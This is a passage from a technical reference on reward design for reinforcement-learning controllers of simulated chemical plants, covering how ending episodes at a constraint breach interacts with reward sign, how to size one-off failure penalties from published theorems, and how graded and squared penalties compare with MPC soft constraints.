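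PC-Gym follows the newer interface, but the example in its README names the two flags `done` and `term`, so it's unclear which one the time limit sets. Running one episode to the time limit without a breach will show which. On the continuous plants, PC-Gym's time limits should count as truncation, since Bloor and colleagues describe the fixed number of steps as an approximation to a task without an end.

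### When failing is a relief

Setting $d=1$ at a failure gives the rest of the run a value of zero. If the reward is −1 at every step, continuing is worth −100, so the controller gets a higher return by failing. Failing lowers the return when each step's reward is 1, because continuing would be worth 100. The tracking rewards in QuarticGym's and PC-Gym's stirred tanks are zero at best, so ending a run early in either plant can only spare the controller negative rewards.

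Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, measured how much the reward's sign matters. The task was to balance a double pendulum, and a run ended when it fell. Kobayashi compared the original reward, which is positive at every step, with a version made always negative by subtracting the maximum, 10, at each step. The table gives the mean score of 12 trained policies for each of two algorithms, one based on PPO and one on SAC.

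| Value assumed after a fall | PPO-based, positive reward | PPO-based, negative reward | SAC-based, positive reward | SAC-based, negative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,500.9 | 35.6 | 8,662.3 | 35.5 |
| Critic's estimate, as if the run went on | 1,030.8 | 61.2 | 9,357.1 | 6,442.9 |
| Critic's estimate, deliberately lowered | 8,002.7 | 6,019.9 | 9,358.4 | 8,132.1 |

When the value after a fall was set to zero, both algorithms failed completely on the negative reward. Kobayashi treats this as an estimation error because subtracting a constant from the reward shouldn't change the best policy. That is true only if all runs have the same length or the constant is also subtracted after a run ends. Here a longer run collects more negative rewards, so falling quickly is the best policy under the stated objective, and a better algorithm would only find it sooner. ARS, which has no critic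 and compares total scores, would also favour falling quickly.

The effect also appeared on a real robot, a chain of five motorised joints that had to swing from a bar. The reward was always negative, and a run ended as a failure when any motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the value after failure was set to zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. Using the critic's estimate instead didn't help, because the reward contained no term for current and the learner had no information about why its runs kept ending. Only the lowered estimate produced the swinging motion, though each method had just three training runs. A failure penalty lowers the value of failing more simply, and how large it must be depends on how much negative reward the robot avoids by failing.

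The incentive to end a run by breaching a limit is probably weaker in a well-controlled plant than in Kobayashi's pendulum. Once a policy holds the stirred tank at its setpoint, each further step adds almost no penalty. A learner is most likely to discover that failing reduces its total penalty early in training, when the policy tracks badly and the expected penalty for continuing is high. It may then never see enough normal operation to learn that continuing is better.

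Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, plotted such a trap for a simple pendulum whose controller had a single adjustable number. The best setting was about −0.1, and a poor one near 0 let the pendulum hang down with no effort. Ending runs when the pendulum tipped too far removed that poor solution but, because every step carried a cost, created a new one at 0.5, where the controller drove the pendulum past the limit to stop the costs. A bonus for every step survived removed the new trap, as did replacing each cost $c$ with the reward $e^{-c}$, which is always positive. In a separate test without early endings, the exponential rewards slowed the search for a solution. On a plant, they would also give a controller far from its setpoint little guidance on which way to move, because $e^{-c}$ is nearly flat when $c$ is large.

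Positive rewards cause a different problem when success also ends the run. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared reward signs in small navigation tasks where the learner copied an expert. With positive rewards, the learner never learned the tasks, and every run lasted until the time limit. With negative rewards, it did well if completing the task was the only way to end a run, but in a task with several possible endings it tended to stop early and succeeded less often. SMPL's beer plant has several endings, and the controller's aim is to finish quickly. A positive reward for every step would encourage the controller to keep the batch going, while a negative reward for every step would encourage it to fail early unless the penalty for failure is large enough.

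*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a quick test for this kind of bias. The learner can move back and forth between two states until the time limit, or step into a third state that ends the run. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A sound algorithm continues the run in the positive version and ends it at once in the negative one. An algorithm that behaves the same way in both has a bias built into its code, which is worth knowing before using it on a plant model.

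### PC-Gym's two switches

PC-Gym has separate switches for ending a run at a breach (`done_on_cons_vio`) and for deducting from the reward (`r_penalty`), according to the *Constraints* page of its user guide. The last column of this table follows from the learning target above and assumes the package's usual tracking reward, which is never positive.

| `done_on_cons_vio` | `r_penalty` | What the policy can learn |
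|---|---|---|
| False | False | nothing about the limit, since the package only reports violations |
| False | True | to stay inside the limit, and to return after a breach |
| True | False | to breach early, if continuing looks costly |
| True | True | to stay inside, if the deduction exceeds the costs that ending avoids, but not how to return |

Ending the run at a breach with no deduction is risky with a tracking reward, because the policy can learn to breach limits to escape further penalties for tracking error. It becomes sensible if every step earns a positive reward, because a breach then forfeits the reward from the rest of the run. Bloor and colleagues also offer a sparse reward of 1 when the plant is close to its setpoint and 0 otherwise, under which ending the run never spares the policy a negative reward. Their printed formula has a stray minus sign that would give a reward of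 1 at every step, so it needs correcting first. The sparse reward deters breaches only once the policy reaches the setpoint often enough for an early end to reduce its total reward.

The guide's example keeps the reactor between 319 and 331 kelvin, with the deduction on and early ending off. Its code stores the limits as `cons` but passes `constraints`, so anyone copying it has to change one of the names. Bloor and colleagues used the same settings with a tighter range, 321 to 327 kelvin. A DDPG controller trained with a deduction that grew with the violation learned to stay within the range, while one trained without it overshot when the setpoint changed. They didn't report a version that ended runs at a breach, so their experiment doesn't establish whether ending runs or letting them continue works better on this reactor.

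### Ending runs as a safety method

Sun and colleagues argue that ending runs can replace more elaborate methods for learning under constraints. In their formulation, a run ends as soon as its accumulated violations exceed a permitted budget, and the learner receives a final reward $r_e$. They prove that if $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy for this task is also the best for the original constrained task. Ending runs this way does not change the score of a policy that stays within the budget, and a low enough $r_e$ makes any policy that exceeds the budget score worse than every policy that complies. The proof assumes a plant without randomness. With random disturbances, even the best controller may sometimes breach a limit, and a very low $r_e$ then favours excessive caution.

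They also show that early ending can speed up learning. For a plant with a finite number of states $|S|$, of which $|S_c|$ are forbidden and impossible to leave, they compare the reward lost during learning with and without early ending. In the worst case, the loss without it is larger by a factor of at least

$$\frac{|S|}{|S|-|S_c|+1}$$

If half of 1,000 states are forbidden, the factor is about 2 (calculated for this reference). This saving is useful but modest, and a real plant's states are continuous.

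In the main test, an agent had 32 steps to get from the centre of a 16-by-16 maze to a goal without touching lava. The reward was 30 for each step at the goal and -0.1 for every other step, and touching lava ended the run with $r_e=-10$. That penalty is about three times the total for wandering for a whole run, so the agent could not gain by touching lava to end the run early. The comparison included TD3, a close relative of DDPG, and two methods designed for constraints, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

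| Method | Successes, easy maze | Successes, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| CPO | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Early ending, TD3 with memory | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The result in the last row is not due to early ending alone, because Sun and colleagues also gave their version of TD3 a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps, to help it cope with the limited range of states. In a separate comparison where every run started from the centre, this version did much better than plain TD3. Tests on three simulated walking and hopping robots give clearer evidence for early ending. Both versions of TD3 learned to move when a fall ended the run, but neither did when the run continued. A controller learns little from the steps after a robot has fallen, and the same is probably true after a reactor runaway.

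Sun and colleagues ended runs at the first violation even in tasks that allowed a budget of violations, such as 25 per run, and still got the best combination of high reward and few violations. They also explain that this would fail if an agent had to cross a forbidden strip once to reach the rest of the map, because it would never learn what to do on the far side. Process plants present the same problem during a change of product grade, when a reactor has to pass through a period of off-specification output. If the run ended at the first off-specification sample, the controller could never learn to complete the change.

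## Setting the size of a one-off failure penalty

When a breach ends the run, the failure penalty has to make failing worse than carrying on. Zhang and colleagues follow a simple rule in SMPL. If $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward possible in one step and $N$ is the maximum number of steps, the penalty $P$ satisfies

$$P\le r_{\min}\,N$$

Suppose no step can score below −10 and a run lasts at most 100 steps. The worst run that survives then scores −1,000, while a controller that fails on its first step scores $P$, the failure penalty. If $P$ were −500, a controller that tracks badly could improve its score by failing at once. If $P$ were −1,000, failing at once would score the same as the worst surviving run, and with any lower value, surviving would always score higher.

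### What SMPL's penalties imply

Dividing each penalty by the number of steps gives the worst step reward that it can cover (calculated for this reference).

| Plant | Failure penalty | Maximum steps | Implied worst step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred tank | −1,000 | 100 | −10 |
| Atropine | −100,000 | 60 | −1,667 |
| Penicillin | −100 | 1,150 | −0.087 |
| Antibodies | −100 | 200 | −0.5 |
| Beer | −200 | 200 | −1 |

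The rule works only if ordinary rewards stay above the figure in the last column. The tracking reward in QuarticGym's reactor can fall well below that figure when a run starts close to normal. A tank that starts 1 °C from its normal temperature and drifts to 11 °C above normal scores about −40 per step on temperature alone, while still 38 °C below the limit, and about 25 such steps reduce the total reward as much as failing does.

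SMPL's shared code does not enforce the rule either, because it sets the minimum ordinary reward at $P$ and the rule needs $P/N$. In the stirred tank, a run that survives could in principle total close to −100,000, while one that fails at once gets −1,000. A larger penalty doesn't fix this, because it also lowers the minimum ordinary reward.

A better fix is to rescale the reward by dividing each squared distance from normal by the largest squared distance possible within the limits, instead of by the starting one. All three terms, and their average, then lie between −1 and 0, and the rule gives a penalty of only −100.

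The rule also compares surviving only with failing on the first step. A run that fails later keeps the rewards it has already earned, which matters when they are positive. Zhang and colleagues report a mean reward of 1,322.5 for the antibody plant under MPC. If that is an average per step, which is how SMPL's reporting code calculates its scores, the penalty of 100 is less than a tenth of the average reward for one step. Even after the penalty, a policy that earned 10% more per step and then failed at step 190 would total about 274,800, more than the 264,500 the MPC controller would earn over all 200 steps (calculated for this reference).

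To rank every failed run below every surviving one, the penalty must also cancel the best possible earnings before the failure. If $r_{\max}$ is the highest step reward and is not negative, the condition is

$$P< N\,r_{\min}-(N-1)\,r_{\max}$$

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose a more general version, the "Minmax penalty":

$$\bar R_{\min}=\min\left\{r_{\min},\;(r_{\min}-r_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

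Here $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of a run under any policy that eventually ends it. $C$ measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a plant without randomness and close to 0 in a very random one. With $r_{\max}=0$, $D=N$ and $C=1$, the formula reduces to SMPL's rule. They prove that any penalty below this value gives an optimal policy with the lowest achievable chance of failure. They also state that any weaker penalty gives an unsafe policy. That can't be true in general, since some rewards make safe operation the best policy with hardly any penalty.

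SMPL's `dense_reward=False` setting avoids the problem of reward accumulated before a failure. The controller receives no reward until the run ends. It then receives the run's total reward if the run succeeded, or only the penalty if it failed. Every failed run therefore scores exactly $P$, no matter when it fails. The drawback is that one reward per run gives the controller little guidance on 200 decisions.

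### Discounting and rare failures

SMPL's rule adds up rewards without discounting them, but most algorithms discount future rewards. A penalty of −1,000 that arrives 50 steps from now is discounted to about −605 at a discount factor of 0.99 and about −5 at 0.9.

Discounting the penalty is less of a problem if the controller can still avoid the failure until shortly before it happens, because the penalty is then only a step or so away and keeps almost its full weight. Discounting does harm when failure becomes unavoidable long before the breach. Suppose a choice now leads to certain failure in 50 steps, with perfect tracking until then. At a discount factor of 0.99, that choice is worth −605, while the worst surviving run, 100 steps at −10 each, is worth −634. The failing run therefore scores higher, even though the penalty satisfies SMPL's rule.

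The discount factor also affects which $N$ to use. If a continuous plant keeps running after the simulated time limit, and the learning code handles that limit correctly, the worst total is $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the length of the run. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is equivalent to $N = 100$, which matches the length of the stirred tank's runs. The atropine plant's runs last 60 steps, so its penalty would have to be about −167,000 instead of −100,000. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the stirred tank's penalty would have to be −10,000.

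A one-off penalty can be too small to deter occasional failures. Suppose that running the reactor closer to its limit adds 5 points to every successful run. With a penalty of 1,000 and ordinary scores near zero, the change still raises the average score if it makes fewer than about 0.5% of runs fail, since $0.005\times1{,}000=5$. A run of the stirred tank covers ten minutes, so at one failure in 200 runs, the highest-scoring controller could fail about every 33 hours of operation. For one failure a year to cancel the same gain, the penalty would have to be about 263,000 (calculated for this reference).

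A designer can turn this calculation around and start from the risk that the operator accepts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends comparing three outcomes: a safe default, a risky plan that succeeds and the same plan when it fails. For a plant, the safe default could be a run under the existing controller. If $G$ is the total score of each run and $q$ the highest acceptable chance of failure, the failed run should score no more than

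$$G_{\text{fail}}=G_{\text{success}}-\frac{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{safe}}}{q}$$

If the existing controller scores −20, the more ambitious one scores −15, and the operator accepts one failure in 1,000 runs, a failed run should score −5,015 or lower.

The same work applied the test to published reward functions for self-driving cars. Of the nine that could be checked, seven scored a car that crashed halfway to its destination above one that stayed parked. Even the strictest of the nine would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds are estimated to. The test doesn't require a trained controller, because the scores follow from the reward function alone.

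### How large is large enough

Two groups have proved that a finite penalty can be enough, and both results depend on how long the plant takes to fail once failure is unavoidable.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it is still within its limits but every sequence of actions leads to a violation. They assume that the plant has no randomness, that step rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that a violation follows within $H$ steps of entering an irrecoverable state. In their set-up, a failed plant stays failed and receives $-C$ at every step for ever. They prove that every safe action is then worth more than every unsafe one if

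$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}$$

The proof compares two extremes. The best that an unsafe action can bring is $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on, which has the discounted total

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H})-C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}$$

In the worst case, a safe action is followed by a reward of $r_{\min}$ at every step for ever, which totals $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Requiring the first total to be smaller than this one and solving for $C$ gives the condition. A reward of $-C$ at every step for ever totals $-C/(1-\gamma)$, so this is the equivalent one-off penalty.

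To apply this to the stirred tank, $H$ has to be estimated. With the concentration at 1, the level and outflow normal and the coolant at 15 °C from the first step, a tank that starts at 68 °C recovers, while one that starts at 69 °C passes 100 °C after about eight steps. Slightly below 69 °C the delay is longer, so ten steps is a reasonable round figure. The level needs no such allowance, because the controller can reverse it at any time by changing the outflow. With step rewards floored at −10 and never above zero, the theorem gives these one-off penalties (all calculated for this reference):

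| Steps from the point of no return to the breach | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −1,000 | −10,000 |
| 10 | −287 | −1,106 | −10,101 |
| 50 | −19,403 | −1,653 | −10,513 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, SMPL's −1,000 is therefore about 10% short of the guaranteed value. The table also shows that the discount factor has two opposing effects. Raising it gives more weight to the future costs that a controller escapes by failing, so a larger penalty is needed when failure is quick. Lowering it shrinks the penalty before the controller reaches it, which greatly weakens its effect when failure is slow.

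These figures are cautious, because they assume that a safe controller might score −10 at every step for ever. A controller that can bring the reactor back to its setpoint does much better. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, take account of this. They also assume a plant without randomness and a longest time to failure, $T_f$, once failure is unavoidable. Any penalty larger in size than $p^{*}$ is sufficient, where

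$$p^{*}=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right]$$

$R_U$ is the highest step reward available once failure is unavoidable. $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for a step that keeps the plant recoverable, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for any other step. $V_{\min}$ is the value of the best safe control from the worst recoverable state. If the penalty is above $p^{*}$, every optimal controller avoids failure wherever possible and is also the best of the controllers that do so, so in theory a larger penalty does no harm.

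Suppose that the best safe controller loses at most 50 points, after discounting, from any recoverable state of the stirred tank. With $R_U=R_{\text{out}}=0$, $R_{\text{in}}=-10$, $T_f=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the formula gives

$$p^{*}=\frac{10/0.99+50}{0.904}\approx 66$$

So a penalty of −67 would be enough, about a sixteenth of the earlier figure (calculated for this reference). If $V_{\min}$ were −1,000, as in the worst case above, the result would be 1,117, close to the figure from the other theorem. A user can estimate $V_{\min}$ by running an MPC controller from the hardest starts it can handle without failing and taking its worst discounted score. The best possible controller would score at least as well from those starts, so the estimate is cautious for them. It does not cover harder, untested starts.

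#### Reducing the penalty needed

The formula also shows how to reduce the penalty needed. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, using a discount factor of 0.6. When the only reward was 1 for resting at the target, any penalty above zero was enough. When they instead rewarded being near the target position at any speed, the satellite could earn rewards while already certain to fail, and the penalty had to reach 111. A reward that subtracted points for high speed and thrust, even in safe states, needed a penalty of 136. The squared-distance rewards in the stirred tanks also subtract points during safe operation, which raises the required penalty.

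On a continuous plant, adding a constant to every step's reward can make the required penalty much smaller. If the stirred tank's rewards ran from 0 to 10 instead of −10 to 0, the penalty required by the first theorem would fall from 1,106 to 106 (calculated for this reference). *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) switches to positive rewards for a related reason. Its method scales down all of a step's rewards when a violation is likely, so any negative rewards would also shrink towards zero, which would weaken the penalty for the violation.

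Massiani and colleagues also recommend penalising the earliest of several states that lead to the same failure. In the reactor, ending the run at 85 °C instead of 100 °C would shorten the delay between the decisive mistake and the penalty.

#### Where the theorems stop

Neither theorem covers a plant with random disturbances. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension in which an action is safe if its chance of ever leading to failure can be kept below $p$, and a riskier action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. When rewards are never positive, their condition needs $q\gamma^{H}$ to exceed $p$, but they note that $q$ can't exceed $p$, so no penalty satisfies the condition as written. The difficulty is real, because two actions with almost the same chance of failure can lie on opposite sides of $p$, and a larger penalty then lowers the value of both.

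A penalty is also a poor way to obtain a particular level of risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions, a safe one that earns nothing and a risky one that earns 1 and then fails. The discount factor is 0.1, and the allowed discounted risk is 0.01, so the controller may choose the risky action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so no penalty singles out the 10% that the designer wanted.

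SAC needs separate treatment because its random policy gives every action some probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty makes such a policy perfectly safe, but that a penalty above a finite threshold makes the policy's most likely action safe in every recoverable state. A user should therefore test SAC with its most likely action as well as with randomly sampled ones. The required penalty rises with the temperature, the setting that controls SAC's bonus for varied actions, and a high enough temperature makes any fixed penalty too small.

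That bonus can be useful when the penalty is adequate. In a pendulum test with a limit of 90 degrees and a penalty of 90, higher temperatures made the controller stay further from the limit and withstand stronger disturbances to its actions, but also made it perform worse. On a hopping robot with a penalty of 500, training at higher temperatures sometimes produced a robot that stood still.

These results all describe the best possible policy, which may differ from the one a training run finds. Massiani and colleagues say it remains open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the values. Updating a network's estimate for one state usually changes its estimates for neighbouring states too, so a low value just outside a limit can pull down the estimates just inside it.

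### What goes wrong when it is too large

Very large penalties make the critic hard to train in practice, even if they are harmless in theory. Critics usually learn by reducing the squared error of their estimates, and squaring gives large errors disproportionate influence. In a batch of 256 stored steps where one is an unexpected failure with an error of 1,000 and the other 255 have errors of about 1, the failure accounts for 99.97% of the total squared error (calculated for this reference). The update then does little to improve the estimates for ordinary operation, where differences of a few tenths may separate good valve settings from mediocre ones. Multiplying all rewards by 0.001 shrinks the errors but leaves that proportion unchanged.

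Methods that compare whole runs have a similar difficulty. If 1% of runs fail at a penalty of 1,000, failures alone give the scores a standard deviation of about 100. If two policies both fail at that rate but differ by 5 points in ordinary operation, a learner would need about 3,200 runs of each before the gap reached twice its standard error (calculated for this reference). For the stirred tank, that is about 320,000 steps per policy, out of the 2 million that Zhang and colleagues used for each online algorithm. With SMPL's atropine penalty of 100,000, this standard deviation would be a hundred times larger.

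Too large a penalty usually leads to unstable training or timid control. *CSPO* (2026) says that large penalty coefficients can increase the variance of the gradient and lead to overly conservative behaviour. In process control, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) warns that too large a weight keeps the policy in a region that is safe but far from optimal, while too small a weight makes it ignore the limits. On a reactor, a timid controller might run well below the best temperature and lose yield in every batch, which a count of failures would not show.

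*Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (2021) describes tuning the weight by hand between these two extremes for a DDPG controller. The controller broke the limits early in training but eventually stayed inside them. It could still violate them in testing because training had covered only a limited number of disturbances, and no choice of penalty corrects for disturbances missing from training.

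These two works describe the trade-off qualitatively, and both use penalties that grow with the violation. The closest published comparison to a one-off penalty comes from outside process control. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) studied a task in which several agents had to collect data and then reach their final positions. It trained PPO 30 times for each of three rewards and counted the steps needed to finish.

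| Treatment of an unsuccessful run | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| Large penalty at the end | 105.79 ± 33.8 |
| No penalty | 27.84 ± 0.665 |
| Lagrangian penalty, which treats the end condition as a constraint with its own weight | 18.08 ± 0.845 |

The large penalty gave much worse results than no penalty, and those results varied far more between training runs. Early in training, most simulated runs probably fail, so giving them all the same penalty provides little information about which came closest to succeeding. The comparison tested only one large value, so it can't show whether a moderate one would have worked.

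Experiments that tried several values found that the useful range can be narrow:

- *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tried weights of 1, 5 and 50 on violations at each step. On a task where a simulated four-legged robot runs in a circle, a weight of 1 produced massive violations, while a weight of 5 produced a robot that never learned to earn any reward.
- *Monolithic vs. hybrid controller for multi-objective Sim-to-Real learning* (2021) varied the penalty for nearly hitting an obstacle and ran 1,000 simulated tests for each setting. Above a penalty of 4, the robot's success rate dropped significantly.
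- *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) tried weights up to 100 on simulated robots. Weights of 1 or more usually reduced both violations and reward, but no value reliably kept the policy within its limit.
- Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied a true one-off penalty from 0 to −5 in a small grid world with lava, where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. Small penalties gave unsafe policies and large ones took longer to learn.

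Thomas and colleagues also found with their own algorithm that a larger $C$ led to substantially fewer violations but slower gains in reward. The numerical thresholds do not carry over to a chemical plant, because they depend on the size of the other rewards. A penalty of 5 is huge if an ordinary step earns 0.01 but negligible if it earns 1,000. None of these experiments varied a one-off penalty on a process plant, so anyone training a controller for such a plant should expect to compare penalty sizes themselves.

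### Choosing and checking a value

The following steps use the results above. The stirred tank serves as the example, with a discount factor of 0.99.

1. **Fix the range of ordinary rewards.** Scale the reward so that its lowest and highest values are known, and put any floor in the reward function itself, since SMPL's built-in floor moves with the penalty. For the tank, dividing by the largest distances within the limits gives a range of −1 to 0.
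2. **Estimate the delay before failure.** Start the simulator from progressively worse states and apply the strongest corrective action. The longest time from a state that can't be saved to the breach is $H$, about ten steps for the tank.
3. **Calculate the penalty that makes failing unprofitable.** Thomas and colleagues' formula gives about −111 for the rescaled tank. If a good MPC controller exists, the other formula may justify a smaller value. For a batch with a real time limit and rewards that are never positive, SMPL's rule is a reasonable starting point, with an allowance for $H$ if the algorithm discounts.
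4. **Calculate the penalty that matches the acceptable risk.** Divide the largest plausible gain from risky operation by the acceptable chance of failure per run. If running close to the limit could add 0.5 points and the operator accepts one failure in 1,000 runs, the result is −500. Use the larger of the two penalties, here −500.
5. **Score some runs by hand before training.** Useful examples are an immediate failure, a failure near the end, a run with poor but safe control, and a good run. Calculate the totals both with and without the discount factor. If either failed run outscores the poor but safe one, the reward needs changing.
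6. **Train with several values.** A third of the calculated penalty, the penalty itself and three times as much make a sensible first set, with several random seeds for each. Compare the policies from the same starting states, and record failures separately from the ordinary score, so that a change in the penalty can't change the measure of success.
7. **Look for timid control.** If a larger penalty lowers the ordinary score without reducing failures, it is too large for that algorithm. If failures continue at every value, check whether the starting states are recoverable at all.

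The penalty also has to match across SMPL's functions. The evaluation function accepts an `error_reward` that overwrites the plant's own, and the function that records data for offline learning has a separate default of −1,000 for every plant. For atropine, that default is a hundredth of the plant's normal penalty, so passing the chosen value explicitly each time is safest.

Step 4 sometimes gives a penalty thousands of times larger than any ordinary reward, as in the example of one failure a year. Reducing it until training becomes stable would also make the controller accept more risk. It is better to keep the trainable penalty from step 3 and meet the stricter requirement by some means other than the reward.

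## Penalties that grow with the violation or change during training

A one-off penalty treats a tank at 101 °C and a tank at 140 °C alike. With a graded penalty, the run usually continues, and each step outside the limits brings a deduction that grows with the distance. PC-Gym's version is

$$r_{\text{con}}=r-\lambda\sum_i \max\big(0,\;g_i(x,u)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $\lambda$ is the weight, and $g_i$ is the amount by which the plant exceeds limit $i$, so $g_i$ is negative when the plant is inside the limit. If a temperature $T$ must stay between 321 and 327 kelvin, then $g_1=T-327$ and $g_2=321-T$.

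### One excursion, three deductions

Suppose the temperature rises above the 327 K limit for four steps and then falls back below it. The table, calculated for this reference, compares a fixed deduction of 1 per violated step with linear and squared deductions, both with a weight of 1.

| Step | Temperature (K) | Excess (K) | Fixed | Linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 326 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
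| 2 | 328 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 330 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 329 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 327.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 326 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 6.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 14.25 |

The fixed deduction is the same at 330 K as at 328 K, so the learner gets no signal that cooling the tank from one to the other is progress. The linear deduction falls by the same amount for each degree of cooling towards the limit. With the squared deduction, the peak accounts for 63% of the total and small excesses add very little. A controller that held the tank at 327.1 K for 65 steps would have the same total excess of 6.5, but would lose 65 points under the fixed rule, 6.5 under the linear one and only 0.65 under the squared one.

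A squared penalty might be preferable when short, large peaks are the main concern, while a linear one suits damage that builds up with time and temperature. The size of both penalties depends on the units used. Expressing the excess as a fraction of a 50 K range divides the linear total by 50 and the squared total by 2,500, so the weight needs changing too.

A graded penalty also increases the one-off penalty needed if the run ends at a second, outer limit. In the rescaled stirred tank, ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 0. If each degree above 80 °C deducts 1 point, a step just below the 100 °C limit can score −21. By SMPL's rule, the one-off penalty for a run of 100 steps then rises from 100 to 2,100 (calculated for this reference). If it stayed at 100, a controller stuck at 95 °C would score higher by letting the reactor run away.

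### Why a linear deduction can match a hard limit

MPC designers faced the same choice decades ago. If a disturbance pushes the plant outside its limits, the solver may find no sequence of moves that satisfies them, leaving the controller with no action to send. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which permits a violation but penalises it. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) is the standard reference on how large the penalty should be.

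A one-variable example shows the main result. Suppose the best temperature for production is 330 K, the limit is 327 K, and the cost of running at temperature $T$ is $\tfrac12(T-330)^2$. With a hard limit, the best choice is 327 K. The table, calculated for this reference, gives the violation that remains when a penalty replaces the hard limit.

| Weight | Linear penalty: excess (K) | Squared penalty: excess (K) |
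|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.015 |

At the 327 K limit, production cost falls by 3 points per kelvin as the temperature rises. A linear penalty of more than 3 points per kelvin outweighs this saving, so the controller stops at the limit. The squared penalty has a slope of zero at the limit, so a small enough violation always reduces the production cost by more than the penalty adds, and the controller exceeds the limit by $3/(1+2w)$ kelvin for any weight $w$.

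The figure of 3 is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the cost would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly. *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC* (Wu and Braatz, 2024) gives the general condition for linear MPC. The linear penalty returns the same solution as the hard-limited problem if that problem has a solution and the weight exceeds the largest multiplier there, whereas a squared penalty would need an infinite weight.

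But nobody knows the multipliers before solving the problem, and they change with the plant's state. Kerrigan and Maciejowski found a way to calculate a sufficient weight by solving a series of linear programs. Wu and Braatz consider this too complicated for most uses and suggest tuning the weight like any other. Choosing a huge value is also risky, since *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large linear term may do harm.

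The guarantee is even weaker in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) notes that the penalised and constrained problems are still equivalent once the penalty weight exceeds the largest multiplier, but that the theory gives no usable range for the weight. A trained network also only approximates the best policy, and an error of 0.2 K near the limit produces violations whatever the form of the penalty.

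The squared form is still common. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* uses it for process control, summing the penalty over every limit and time step, but penalises violations of limits stricter than the real ones. The gap between the two sets of limits can absorb the small violations that a squared penalty allows.

### PC-Gym's reactor experiment

Bloor and colleagues tested the linear penalty on PC-Gym's stirred tank. They trained two DDPG controllers to follow changes in the concentration setpoint, with the temperature limited to between 321 and 327 K. One received only the ordinary tracking reward, and the other also received the penalty, with a weight of 1. Each then ran the plant 50 times.

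| Controller | Reported violation measure |
|---|---|
| DDPG, tracking reward only | 0.0727 |
| DDPG, graded penalty | 0.0003 |
| MPC with a perfect model | 0.0000 |

The graded penalty made tracking somewhat worse. The second controller scored 0.016 below the ideal MPC controller. Bloor and colleagues call this gap substantial and conclude that the controller was more cautious than necessary. In their main benchmark, which had no temperature limits, DDPG's gap on the same reactor was 0.008.

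The two DDPG figures, 0.0727 and 0.0003, look like shares of steps, although the printed formula defines the measure as the share of runs that contain a violation. With 50 runs, that share could only be a multiple of 0.02. But 50 runs of 60 steps make 3,000 steps, and 218 violated steps out of 3,000 give 0.0727, while a single one gives 0.0003. This calculation was made for this reference, and Bloor and colleagues do not say that the figures are shares of steps.

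If that is right, the controller with the penalty violated a limit in one of 50 runs, or 2%. The other controller's 218 violated steps must have come from at least four runs and could have come from all 50. The graded penalty clearly worked here, but "0.0003" does not mean that three runs in 10,000 failed.

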